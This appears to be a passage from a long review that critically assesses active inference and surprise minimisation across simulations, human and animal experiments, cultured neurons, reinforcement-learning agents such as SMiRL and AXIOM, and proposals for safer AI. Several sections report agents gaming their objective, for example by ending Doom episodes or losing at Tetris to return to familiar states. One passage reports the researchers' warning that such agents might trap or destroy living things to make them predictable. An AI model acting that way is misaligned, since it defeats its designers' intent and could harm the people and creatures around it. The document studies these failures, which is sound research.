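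Torresan and colleagues trace this to the risk term. When the preference is concentrated on the goal, a confident forecast of the wrong tile is further from it than a vague forecast is. Suppose the preference for the goal tile is 0.92 and for each of the others 0.01. An agent that is certain of landing on a wrong tile has a risk of 4.605 nats at that step, compared with 1.906 if it considers every tile equally likely. The table gives the total risk over four steps for a familiar route that reaches the goal on the last move and for a sequence whose results are completely unknown.

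| Plan | Final goal only | A goal for every step |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar route to the goal | 13.90 | 0.33 |
| Unknown sequence | 7.62 | 7.62 |

An agent with only a final goal is penalised for being certain about the three tiles it must cross to reach it. Judged on risk alone, the agent does better by trying something it knows nothing about. Setting a goal for every step removes the penalty, but it requires someone to know the route already, and the agents with such goals learnt less about the rest of the grid.

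Torresan and colleagues recommend softer goals to limit the problem when the designer can't specify a route. Their evidence is slight, since agents with a soft final goal reached it only a little more often than those with a hard one. Softening doesn't change the entropy bonus, so it can help only by improving the scores of the tiles along the way. Extreme sharpening would also work, as in the reward-maximising limit. In the example, the familiar route scores better once the preference for each wrong tile falls below about one in seven million.

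The experiment had some protection against bad plans. Unfamiliar sequences did badly on variational free energy, which lowered their probability, and the agents chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the sequences in which it came next. Trying an unfamiliar sequence also taught the agent where it led, so the attraction wore off. Torresan and colleagues see this attraction as an extra, implicit drive to explore.

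In their grid, the worst result of exploring was a failed attempt. But suppose one tile is a pit, and the designer gives it a preference of 0.0001, a hundredth of the preference for each of the other wrong tiles. The unknown sequence now has a risk of 9.66 nats, while the familiar route, which avoids the pit, still has about 13.9. On risk alone, the agent prefers the unknown sequence, even though it predicts a one-in-nine chance of being in the pit at every step.

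## What people, animals and cultured neurons do

Some people behave like the simulated agent that preferred an unknown route with a possible pit. They swallow laundry detergent capsules for a video, set themselves alight as a prank, or practise yoga on the railing of a high balcony. They look like counterexamples to *Predictive coding in psychopathology*, which describes the brain as striving "not to discover novelty for its own sake, but to minimize surprise".

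A philosopher who raised this problem in 2022 calls them daredevils, and gives their behaviour five defining features:

- no biological need or outside threat prompts it;
- it isn't typical of the species;
- it carries a greatly increased risk of injury or death;
- it has no apparent biological benefit;
- it is new to the person doing it.

The definition excludes behavior typical of a species, so it leaves out male praying mantises, which mate with females that may eat them, and worker ants that burst their own bodies to smear an enemy with sticky fluid. It also leaves out trained stunt performers, even the motorcycle jumper Evel Knievel, after whom the philosopher names an imaginary daredevil.

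### Danger that isn't surprising

Bursting kills an ant, so it is more dangerous than being on a balcony railing usually is. But the ant's death is not especially surprising in the technical sense, because a good model of the species would give some probability to bursting in a fight. The philosopher nevertheless infers hazard from surprise, because an organism copes less well with what it did not anticipate. This is a fair rule of thumb, but the trawlerman's winter storms are dangerous even though he expects them.

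The definition requires the behaviour to be new, but the philosopher also counts people who repeat a stunt with fewer and fewer safety precautions. Their stunts become more predictable with repetition, even as they become more dangerous. Daredevils are counterexamples to the claim that living things always avoid hazards, but the free energy principle doesn't imply that claim on its own, as the lifeboat example showed.

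### Three explanations of daredevils

The philosopher offers three explanations as starting points for research. One is that daredevils have faulty priors. Someone who has only seen a stunt on video has never felt the pain or the racing heart that goes with it, and the excited faces on the screen suggest that it is fun, so he underestimates the danger.

Suppose a stunt has a 20% chance of causing injury, but a teenager believes the chance is 1%. His preference distribution gives 0.7 to a thrill, 0.2999 to a dull evening and 0.0001 to an injury. His friend knows the true odds and prefers thrills more strongly, giving 0.98 to a thrill, 0.0199 to a dull evening and 0.0001 to an injury. The table shows the risk of each plan in the active inference sense.

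| Person | Believed chance of injury | Stunt | Dull evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager | 1% | 0.389 | 1.204 |
| Teenager, once he knows the odds | 20% | 1.627 | 1.204 |
| Friend | 20% | 1.358 | 3.917 |

Both perform the stunt, so an observer couldn't tell that only one of them has misjudged it. A researcher could find out by asking them beforehand how dangerous they think it is. If faulty priors explain daredevils in general, daredevils should estimate the danger as lower than their peers do, and a warning that they believe should stop them. These predictions can be tested, but they also follow from any theory in which people weigh probabilities. The explanation also implies that the stunt was never a counterexample, because a teenager who expects it to go well is not choosing something surprising under his own model.

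The second explanation treats daredevil behaviour as a way to gain information. The imaginary Evel comes to a canyon he has never seen and wonders whether he can jump it on his motorcycle. A physicist's calculation would leave out his nerves and his errors of judgement, so jumping is the most informative test available.

Under expected free energy, the information Evel would gain can explain little of why he jumps. If he gives himself an even chance, finding out whether he can make the jump provides 0.693 nats of information, the most that any yes-or-no question can provide. One nat offsets one unit of utility, and failure has a probability of 0.5, so information alone would justify the jump only if dying lowered his utility by less than 1.386 units. For comparison, an electric shock had a utility of −6 for the rat in the earlier example. Evel could also learn a good deal from shorter jumps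 over flat ground, which he would survive.

Seeking information better explains smaller risks. *Predictive Processing in Sport and Exercise Science* gives the example of a cricket batter who plays unconventional shots early in an innings to learn how the ball is swinging and bouncing. He accepts more surprise at first so that he can predict the ball better later, and the worst likely result is losing his wicket.

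The third explanation is that some daredevils have a dopamine deficit. When the brain's dopamine system is weaker, ordinary rewards feel less rewarding, and people may look for more intense ones. Evel, for example, loves a roller coaster that terrifies his friend Norm, but he grows used to it and moves on to riding without a harness.

This comes closest to predicting who will take risks, because researchers could measure dopamine function in advance. But the prediction comes from research on reward, and free energy adds little to it. Once the ride disappoints Evel, he can reduce his prediction error either by accepting that the ride has become dull and stopping, or by continuing to expect a thrill and making the ride more dangerous. The philosopher describes both outcomes but doesn't specify who will choose which, so the free energy part of the account can only describe what Evel did after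 the fact.

### Choosing between snacks

To test whether people reduce surprise, researchers need to know what people want before they choose. In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* (2015), Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues asked 20 students in Salzburg to come hungry and rate 18 snacks, then kept the six in the middle of each student's ranking. Each student made 300 choices between two lotteries, each containing one to four different snacks, all equally likely. At the end, the student received a snack from one of the chosen lotteries.

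Someone who cares only about expected utility gains nothing when a lottery includes more snacks of the same value. An active inference agent gets an entropy bonus, which is 0 for a single snack and 1.386 nats for four equally likely ones. It would choose a draw among four snacks over a sure snack unless the sure snack's utility was more than 1.386 above the average of the four. In half the trials, the researchers offered lotteries with similar expected utility but different numbers of snacks.

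The researchers compared models with and without entropy in two ways. One was a regression that used the students' own ratings and controlled for the variance of the utilities, which is how economists often measure risk. The other was a decision model that estimated each student's preferences from their choices. The researchers scored the models with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. On their scale, a less negative score is better.

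| Analysis | Total without entropy | Total with entropy | Students whose choices fit better with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on ratings | −5,464 | −5,029 | 16 of 20 |
| Decision model, precision estimated for each student | −4,957 | −4,680 | 15 of 20 |
| Decision model, same precision for all | −5,167 | −5,171 | 12 of 20 |

The evidence favours entropy, but unevenly. In the second analysis, one student accounts for 182 points of the entropy model's 276-point advantage. Schwartenbeck and his co-authors also used a group comparison that limits the influence of such outliers, and it still favoured entropy. But the total advantage disappears when every student must have the same precision, which here sets how consistently a student picks the option with the better score.

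The first row also overstates how many students liked variety. Fourteen showed a statistically significant preference for higher entropy, but three showed a significant preference for lower entropy. The regression fits those three better with entropy included because it can give entropy a negative weight. (Variance divided the students evenly, with ten seeking it and ten avoiding it.)

When the entropy model strongly favoured one lottery and the utility model didn't, students chose that lottery 75% of the time. The researchers had already fitted both models to the same students' choices, so this result shows how well the entropy model fits those choices more than how well it predicts new behaviour.

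### What a different utility function could explain

Utilities for the six snacks alone can't explain a general preference for longer lists, because a longer list doesn't in itself raise a lottery's expected utility. A value-maximiser with that preference would have to care about something besides the snack, such as the suspense of the draw or the look of a full screen. Schwartenbeck and colleagues accept that a utility model could include this, but they argue that the preference for entropy follows from surprise minimisation, whereas a utility theorist would have to add it as a separate assumption.

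They describe the preference as "keeping options open", but the students had no options to keep open, and they learned nothing from the draw that would help them choose better later.

In a second experiment, 19 people chose between sets of colours, and a square in a colour from the chosen set then appeared on the screen for four seconds. They tended to choose the set with more colours, although there was nothing to win. The researchers take this as evidence for surprise minimisation because the colours had no explicit utility. The result fits just as well with a simple liking for more items.

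The experiments could not separate a preference for entropy from a preference for longer lists, because every item in a set was equally likely. Suppose one lottery contained four snacks with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and another contained two with equal probabilities. The first has more snacks but an entropy of only 0.168 nats, compared with 0.693 for the second. If all the snacks were equally good, someone who seeks entropy should choose the second lottery, and someone who just likes a longer list should choose the first.

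*Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* treats the result as extending utility maximisation rather than refuting it. This reading is more accurate, since all 20 students also leaned towards snacks they rated more highly. The experiment also provides little evidence about danger, because the researchers had removed every snack that a student strongly disliked, leaving a mediocre snack as the worst outcome.

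Other researchers have linked surprise to the opposite attitude, risk aversion. In *Surprise Acts as a Reducer of Outcome Value in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Sumiya and Katahira (2020) propose that people value an outcome less when it surprises them, whether it is better or worse than they predicted. They measure surprise by the size of the prediction error. Suppose someone has learnt that a gamble pays £0 or £100 with equal probability and so predicts £50. Both results miss the prediction by £50. If each pound of error takes 20p off an outcome's value, each outcome loses £10. The gamble is then worth £40 on average, and the person prefers a sure £50.

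So the two models of surprise make opposite predictions about whether people like or dislike a spread of outcomes. Calling both "surprise minimisation" would let almost any attitude to gambles count as support for it.

### Neurons that play Pong

Experimenters can't fully control people's tastes, but a layer of neurons in a dish has no known tastes of this kind. Earlier researchers had found that cultured neurons can separate a mixed signal into its sources (blind source separation), as a listener picks out one voice at a party. Those cultures could not affect the signals they received. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called DishBrain, which gave cultures some control by connecting them to a simulated game of Pong.

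The neurons came from mouse embryos or human stem cells and grew on a chip that could both stimulate them and record their activity. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position by where and how fast they stimulated the culture. Activity in some regions moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down. After a hit, the whole culture received a predictable burst at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, it received unpredictable stimulation at 5 pulses a second for four seconds, and the ball restarted in a random direction. If neurons act to avoid unpredictable input, they should learn to hit the ball.

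Rallies became longer on average between the first five minutes of a session and the next fifteen, both in the 101 sessions with mouse neurons (t = 6.15) and in the 138 with human neurons (t = 10.44), where t is the average improvement divided by its standard error. If the test paired the two periods of each session, the average improvements were about 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations. Three kinds of control showed no such improvement: chips with no cells, a simulated paddle driven by random noise, and live cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball.

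The figures for human neurons need some caution because part of the improvement was recovery from a bad start. In the first five minutes, these cultures did worse than the empty chips and the random paddle, although they later did better than all the controls. The 138 sessions also came from only 11 cultures, so they are not all independent evidence. Kagan and colleagues found no robust improvement from one day to the next, so the cultures seemed to relearn the game each time.

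A follow-up of 486 sessions varied what happened after a miss. Some cultures received the usual feedback. A second group received no stimulation for the same length of time, and then the ball restarted at random. For a third group, the ball bounced and play continued. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved significantly over a session, though the second group did better than the third in the later period.

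Silence after a miss is the dish's equivalent of a dark room, and an agent that wanted monotonous input would try to miss. The researchers reply that after the silence the ball moves in an unpredictable direction, so a miss still leads to more uncertainty than a hit.

Kagan and colleagues' measurements of the neurons fit the theory less well. They used the entropy of the neurons' activity as a stand-in for average surprise. As they had predicted, it was lower during play than at rest and rose after unpredictable stimulation. But once they adjusted for the number of spikes, it was higher after silence than after unpredictable stimulation. If cultures learnt to avoid whatever raised this entropy, they should have learnt the most from silence. The researchers acknowledge that the neurons' entropy doesn't simply mirror that of their input, and call the results supportive but "not conclusive".

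A more basic problem is that the two kinds of feedback differed in length and speed as well as predictability. One was a short, fast burst, and the other was a slow disturbance that lasted forty times as long. The burst may have strengthened whichever connections had just been active, and the disturbance may have weakened them. The researchers mention both possibilities as mechanisms that could carry out free energy minimisation, but such changes could improve the paddle's aim even in a network with no model of the game.

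An experimenter could test this by playing the same irregular four-second pattern after every miss. If cultures avoid unpredictability, the pattern should lose its effect as they learn to predict it, but if they are responding to disturbance, it should keep its effect.

### The dispute over "sentience"

Most of the public criticism was about word choice. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), signed by thirty researchers, described a "widespread negative reaction" among scientists. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) had called the results important but described them as "simple" circuit responses, not science-fiction intelligence.

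Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had used "sentience" in a deflationary sense, to mean responsiveness to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. Similarly, "surprise" in this literature doesn't mean a feeling. They denied overselling the work, conceded that they had left out some relevant earlier research, and suggested that future papers include glossaries.

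Glossaries would help, but a word with an established meaning will mislead readers who see only the title. The definition is also irrelevant to whether avoiding unpredictability caused the learning, because a culture could be sentient in this limited sense and learn for some other reason.

In later research, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compares DishBrain cultures with deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which is better evidence of how quickly neurons learn than of what they are minimising. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* cites an experiment in which a measure of integration in a culture's activity rose and fell with Bayesian surprise (rank correlation 0.879). Bayesian surprise is how far an observation moves a belief. It is highest when a system is learning most, so the correlation is not evidence that the cultures were keeping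 surprise low.

### Fitting a model and testing it against rivals

DishBrain controlled well for the possibility that the paddle moved by luck, but it did not compare active inference with another theory of learning. This gap is common. *Prediction in action*, a review of active inference in decisions and movement, finds existing work broadly consistent with some of the theory's predictions but calls the support "fragmentary" because most studies were not designed to distinguish the theory from its competitors. Another version of the review says more mildly that firm conclusions need more research.

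The review also identifies predictions that could separate the theories. For example, people should choose the more informative of two options with equal utility, and should choose more randomly when they are less sure which plan is best. The snack experiment tested neither prediction, because the draws carried no useful information and each choice was a single step, so the students had no chance to revise their precision as they went.

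Even a comparison with rival models may test only part of a theory. *Surprise-minimization as a solution to the structural credit assignment problem* studied people who made two decisions at once and had to work out which one had earned a reward. It compared a surprise-minimising model with four others and reports that the model's mechanism for inferring the cause captured people's behaviour. None of the other four had this mechanism, so the result is evidence that people infer which decision mattered, but a model that did so without minimising surprise might have matched their behaviour equally well.

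Precision causes a similar problem in studies of perception. Predictive coding, the theory that the brain passes on mainly its prediction errors, implies a weaker response to an expected stimulus. If researchers find a stronger one, a supporter can say that the brain gave the expected stimulus more precision. *Is Predictive Coding Falsifiable?* (2023) shows how to test this explanation. Higher precision should also make the response faster and raise its frequency, so a response that is only stronger would count against the theory. Testing the daredevil explanations this way would require a similar independent measure of what each person believed and wanted.

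Supporters are still trying to tie the theory more closely to evidence. In *The phantastic organ*, Friston and Parr (2026) say the theory is valuable because it generates hypotheses about the brain's anatomy and physiology that experiments can test. Such experiments could show how brains make predictions without showing whether people avoid danger because it is surprising. To test that, researchers could offer people a choice between a familiar option with a known chance of a mild electric shock and an unfamiliar one that they know is safe. Avoiding danger and avoiding surprise would then lead to different choices, which they did not in the snack lotteries or in Pong.

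## What artificial agents built to reduce surprise do

Researchers write a simulated agent's objective themselves, so they don't have to infer it. If an agent is rewarded only for low surprise and still avoids danger, a hidden preference for safety can't explain the avoidance. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) built such agents and trained them by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward.

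### An agent rewarded for familiar states

SMiRL (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning) gives the agent no preference distribution. The agent summarises what has happened since the current episode began as a probability distribution over states, and its expectations come only from that distribution.

1. The agent chooses an action on the basis of the present state, its summary and the time.
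2. The world moves to a new state, and the reward is the log of the probability that the summary gives to that state.
3. The agent adds the new state to the summary and acts again.
4. After a batch of episodes, a standard learning algorithm adjusts the agent's choices to bring more total reward.

In Tetris, the summary records how often each cell of the board has been full. If a cell has been full a tenth of the time, it adds −0.105 to the reward when empty and −2.303 when full. The reward for a board is the sum over all forty cells, so the agent gets more reward by keeping the board similar to how it has been.

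Because the agent sees its own summary, it can also learn to change what will count as familiar. Berseth and colleagues imagine a robot outside in changeable weather. Building a shelter takes it through unfamiliar states, but conditions inside then hardly vary.

### Tetris, fireballs and cliffs

Berseth and colleagues compared SMiRL with two novelty-seeking agents. ICM earned reward for errors in predicting the effects of its actions, and RND earned it for reaching states unlike those it had seen before. The researchers also trained an "oracle" agent on each task's own reward.

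After 3,000 rounds of training in Tetris, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly, never losing and doing as well as an oracle trained to avoid losing. The novelty-seekers built ever more varied piles of blocks, and their scores got worse. In two scenes from the shooting game Doom, the SMiRL agent learnt to dodge fireballs. It also controlled a simulated humanoid robot, which braced itself at the edge of a cliff and stayed on a pedestal while boxes hit it, whereas the novelty-seekers jumped off both the cliff and the pedestal.

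Berseth and colleagues plot the scores as curves, but they give figures for the entropy of the states each agent visited. (Entropy can be negative for continuous quantities, such as the brightness of a pixel.)

| Game | Novelty-seeking (RND) | Random actions | SMiRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 18.6 | 17.1 | 5.2 |
| Doom, *TakeCover* | −4.7 | −5.9 | −13.2 |
| Doom, *DefendTheLine* | 19.6 | 19.9 | −23.4 |

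Acting at random led to nearly as much disorder as seeking novelty, because these games produce disorder on their own. Blocks keep falling and enemies keep firing, so an agent built to seek familiar states has to act to stay in them. Berseth and colleagues chose the games for this reason, and they expected SMiRL to do badly in most Atari games, where little happens until the player acts.

A SMiRL agent can also accept surprise now to avoid more of it later. In a game called *HauntedHouse*, enemies chase the agent, and the doors to a safe room are in different places each time. The trained agent searched for the doors, although searching was more surprising at first. But SMiRL didn't explore enough to discover the safe room until Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting new places.

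The training details are the strongest evidence against treating SMiRL as a cautious agent. In the Doom games, agents learnt to end the episode as soon as possible, since a new episode would return them to a familiar starting state. The researchers had to switch on "god mode", which stops the player from dying. In Tetris, agents quickly stacked the pieces in one tower and lost, so the researchers cleared the board after each loss and continued the same episode.

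This is partly because the reward is the log of a probability, which is never positive, so further moves in Tetris cannot raise the total. An agent that loses after 10 moves at −5 each scores −50, whereas one that survives for 200 moves at −2 each scores −400. If every game runs for a fixed number of moves, losing no longer ends the penalties. Under the argument from persistence, death is surprising only for a creature assumed to survive, and the researchers had to build that assumption into the games.

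### Quiet worlds and noisy televisions

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent with the same objective in a maze where nothing else moved. The agent stood still, as the dark room argument predicts. It also scored zero in the Atari game *Freeway*, where the player steers a chicken across a busy road and staying on the pavement is cautious but earns no points.

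Agents that seek surprise fail in the opposite way. Suppose a television switches at random among eight equally likely channels, and an agent's reward is the surprise of what it sees. Even if the agent knows the odds exactly, it receives an average reward of 2.079 nats per step for as long as it watches. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this "noisy-TV problem" by adding a television to a maze and letting the agent change the channel. According to the paper, a limited model or a poor learning algorithm can cause the same problem in a world with no real randomness.

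*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the noisy TV problem to 1991 work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed rewarding only prediction errors that shrink over time. Later researchers tried making agents ignore anything they can't affect, but that fails when the agent can control the TV.

Random noise still distracts more recent agents. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with an RND bonus spent roughly two to four times as long in a room with a noisy television as an agent trained to reach a goal. The RND agent kept returning to the room even after it had found the goal. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) calls robust exploration around such distractions an open problem and proposes monitoring the agent's learning progress. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026)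 shows that giving more weight to the distant future doesn't help, because a random display keeps producing surprise rewards after the agent has nothing left to learn from it. Rewarding information gain avoids this problem in principle, as it did for the rat and the flickering lamp, but the agent's model must first learn that the noise is random.

### Choosing between more surprise and less

Since each objective works where the other fails, Hugessen and colleagues built an agent that chooses at the start of each episode whether to be rewarded for surprise or for the lack of it. It learns to pick the option that leaves the entropy of its states further, in percentage terms, from that of an agent acting at random. If the random agent's entropy is 50, and the agent can lower its own to 20 or raise it to 60, the differences are 60% and 20%, so it learns to lower surprise.

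Hugessen and colleagues tested this agent in Tetris, the maze and a field of randomly moving butterflies, with a point for every butterfly caught. An agent that only lowers surprise catches butterflies, because this leaves fewer things moving. One that only raises surprise finds its way out of the maze but leaves the butterflies alone. The adaptive agent learnt to raise surprise in the maze and lower it in Tetris, and did well in both. On a large field, it caught more than half the butterflies.

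On a small field, however, the agent avoided the butterflies. The two objectives changed entropy by about the same amount there, and the agent settled on raising surprise. It did the same on a large field crowded with butterflies, where even an agent moving at random caught many, so avoiding them made more difference. Changing the number of butterflies was enough to reverse the agent's behaviour, even though catching one earned a point in every version.

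The weakness is that the agent measures how much it can change entropy, regardless of whether the change is good. A robot in a tidy nursery could change entropy far more by throwing the toys around than by leaving them on the shelves. In several of the simplified Atari games that Hugessen and colleagues tried, including *Space Invaders* and *Seaquest*, skilled and random play produced similar entropy, so controlling entropy did little to help the agent play well.

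*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) uses small versions of the butterfly field and the maze to study a single objective with fixed settings, so nobody has to choose whether the agent should maximise or minimise surprise. Like the earlier work, it finds that minimising surprise in the maze leads to inactivity.

### Keeping track of what is out of sight

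An agent can also lower surprise by looking away. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) built a world with an empty room and a room of particles that move until the agent "tags" them. The agent sees only a small area around itself. When they applied SMiRL to what the agent saw, it often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving.

The solution was to reward the agent for properties of its beliefs instead of its observations. The agent learns a model of hidden states by minimising variational free energy, and uses it to track things it can't currently see. A second set of behaviours, trained only to explore, seeks out situations the model predicts badly. The agent needs this exploration because it has no reason to stop particles it has never encountered.

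Rhinehart and colleagues compared several rewards, which can be illustrated with a goat that wanders at random into one of four fields at every step. An agent can ignore the goat, follow it and see where it is at each step, or shut it in one field. The table gives the long-run average reward per step.

| What the agent does | Certainty | Information gain | Niche creation | IC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
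| Ignores the goat | −1.386 | 0 | −1.386 | 0 |
| Follows the goat | 0 | 1.386 | −1.386 | −1.386 |
| Shuts the goat in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Certainty is the negative entropy of the agent's current belief. Niche creation is SMiRL applied to beliefs, so it penalises both uncertainty and change. IC2, the paper's main method, penalises only how far the current belief diverges from the average belief so far in the episode.

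The experiments partly match the table. Agents rewarded for information gain found the moving objects and watched them without stopping them. IC2 agents sought out the particles and tagged them, and in a Doom arena they turned steadily and shot the monsters. Rewarding the sum of niche creation and information gain also worked well, but this sum scores following the goat the same as shutting it in. In one test, agents trained on this sum trapped a bouncing box against a wall without freezing it, and Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that the box's remaining movement gave the agents extra information.

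IC2 gives ignoring the goat the same score as shutting it in, because it doesn't penalize a belief that never changes, even a useless one. The formula alone therefore can't explain the good results with IC2, which presumably depend partly on how the agent's beliefs changed in these particular worlds. Shutting in the goat is also cautious only from the agent's point of view. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that such agents might trap or destroy living things to make them predictable.

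### AXIOM and the benchmarks

The agents described so far borrow one idea from the free energy principle, but AXIOM, a game-playing system from the company VERSES, is a full active inference agent. It combines four models (*AXIOM*, 2025). The first groups pixels into objects, the second sorts the objects into types, the third learns how they move, and the fourth predicts how they affect one another and when the player will gain or lose points. AXIOM adds components to these models when the existing ones can't account for what it observes.

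AXIOM plans its actions to score points as well as to reduce surprise. Its developers tested it on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten simple games they created, allowing only 10,000 steps of play. They compared it with two reinforcement learning systems: BBF, which learns without a model of the world, and Google DeepMind's DreamerV3, which learns one. The table shows average total scores over ten runs for these systems and for a version of AXIOM that ignored information gain when planning.

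| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

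AXIOM beat both rivals in six games, by a wide margin in Gold and Hunt. Its averages in Cross and Drive were lower than both of theirs, contrary to the paper's claim that it did at least as well as they did in every game. The rivals improved with more training, so the results show that AXIOM learns better from little data, not that it can reach a higher level of skill.

Removing information gain from AXIOM raised its average score in eight of the ten games, though several of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The developers explain that seeking information can lead AXIOM into states that are informative but lose points. In Cross, the version with information gain lost 61 more points on average than the version without it.

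On the same processor, AXIOM took 18 milliseconds per step to update its model and 252 to 534 to plan, while DreamerV3 took 221 to update and 823 to plan. Overall, AXIOM was about two to four times as fast as DreamerV3 but two to four times as slow as BBF, which does no planning and took 135 milliseconds per step. AXIOM's models have at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 420 million for DreamerV3.

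The company makes larger claims in its publicity. VERSES (2025) announced that AXIOM was up to 60% better than DreamerV3, 97% more efficient and 39 times faster at learning. In another release, it put the compute saving at 99%. The timings in the paper imply a saving of 47% to 74% per step, but the company may have measured something else, such as the compute needed to reach a given score.

VERSES cites a third-party validation by Soothsayer Analytics (2025), which examined AXIOM's theory and performance and compared it with DreamerV3. This helps check the reported results, but it covered the developers' own games. VERSES also claims on its *Active Inference Research* page that its robotics system outperformed others on Meta's Habitat benchmark without pre-training. AXIOM's developers acknowledge building in its basic assumptions about objects by hand, and they leave harder games such as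 Atari and Minecraft to future work.

Evidence from outside VERSES is more modest. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) reports that active inference agents often perform about as well as classical reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks, but says most still rely on a learned model and often on explicit planning. Planning still takes a lot of computation, and *JAXbounce* (2026), which tested agents in a Pong-like game with over 10,000 simulations, leaves more efficient ways of choosing plans to later research.

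### What makes these agents cautious

A SMiRL agent braces itself at a cliff edge and stands still in a maze because those actions keep its states familiar in each place. Its behaviour also depends on what it can sense, since, as Berseth and colleagues note, including or leaving out a kind of observation changes what surprises it. A robot with a camera but no temperature sensor might therefore not react to an overheating battery until it saw smoke.

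Designers can also combine a reward for low surprise with the reward for an ordinary task. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added SMiRL's reward, with a weight of about 0.12, to the usual reward in an energy simulation, and energy use became steadier. Berseth and colleagues found that a similar addition helped a humanoid robot learn to walk with fewer falls. They expected this to help when the task involves avoiding unpredictable events, such as falls.

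The robot learnt even faster when the researchers filled its summary with eight recordings of walking before it began, so that walking was already familiar. They also filled the Tetris agent's summary with pictures of boards, and the agent arranged its blocks to imitate them. It even copied a checkerboard, which is a poor position in Tetris because every row has gaps. Similarly, a robot given eight recordings of falls would presumably learn to fall.

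## Whether free energy can make an AI system safer

Agents rewarded only for familiar states were cautious where those states happened to be safe. Active inference gives designers more direct control through the preference distribution. Supporters argue that people could inspect such an agent more easily than today's AI systems, and that agents sharing parts of their models would cooperate with each other and with people.

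### Beliefs and preferences that engineers can read

Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022) make this case most fully in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, a white paper from VERSES, the company behind AXIOM. They describe current AI systems as largely black boxes whose users can't tell how confident the system is. An active inference system would store its beliefs as explicit probabilities, so engineers could query it and review its inferences after an accident.

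If a hospital delivery robot ran into a trolley, for example, engineers could check its log for the probability it had given to the corridor being clear. If that was 0.98, the fault would lie in its beliefs. If it was 0.4 and the robot went ahead anyway, the engineers would want to know why its preferences penalised a collision so lightly. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Active Inference* that an observer can trace any action back through expected free energy to the preferences and beliefs behind it.

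This works only if people understand what the beliefs are about, and they may not if the agent learns its hidden states with a neural network. Friston and colleagues expect the penalty on complexity to favour simpler representations that people can interpret. That is plausible, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

They also want systems to keep track of several kinds of uncertainty. A system may be unsure what a photograph shows because the picture is blurred, because the shape could be a duck or a rabbit, or because the system hasn't learned what rabbits look like. If it can tell these cases apart, it can choose whether to take a sharper picture, look from another angle or study more rabbits. Other Bayesian methods can record the same distinctions, but expected free energy also gives the agent a reason to reduce the uncertainty before it acts.

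Friston and colleagues propose replacing a single reward with preferences of different strengths over many outcomes. An agent might have a strong preference for not being eaten and a weak preference for coffee over tea. They see this as satisfying many constraints at once, which should make it harder for the agent to pursue one goal at the expense of everything else.

Their case for cooperation depends on shared models. Six friends feeling their way around a dark room can quickly agree that it contains an elephant, but only because they all know what a trunk and a tail are. Similarly, AI systems that share parts of a generative model with people could take those people's point of view and predict what they will do. Leventov and plex, in *Free Energy Principle*, say that building such networks can be seen both as a solution to the alignment problem (getting AI systems to do what people intend)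 and as a different way of thinking about it.

The white paper accepts that biased data will produce biased systems whatever the technology, and that society will probably need new regulations and norms as well. It was less cautious about timing, giving a timeframe of one year for the stage it equates with artificial general intelligence. In 2025, however, AXIOM, from its authors' company, was still learning simple games.

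### Language models and the missing loop

Jan Kulveit leads a research group on systems made up of people and AIs. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, a conversation with Filan, he uses active inference to understand existing large language models, not to design replacements for them. A language model learns to predict text much as, on this theory, a brain learns to predict sensations. The main difference, he argues, is that the model's outputs have little effect on what it learns next. They do change the world when people act on them or post them online, and later models train on some of the results, but this feedback is slow.

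Some safety researchers have based proposals on the idea that language models only predict or simulate. Kulveit thinks this purely predictive state is unstable. He expects models to behave more like agents and to understand their own situation better as their actions feed back into their learning more quickly. He compares a pure predictor to someone watching hundreds of security camera feeds from a building without knowing which figure on the screens is them. The quickest way to find out would be to wave and see which figure moves, but a pure predictor can't act.

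Filan objects that the loop is already closed in ordinary use, because every word a model produces becomes part of its next input. Kulveit largely agrees but thinks this matters less than the initial training, which is far longer and has no such loop.

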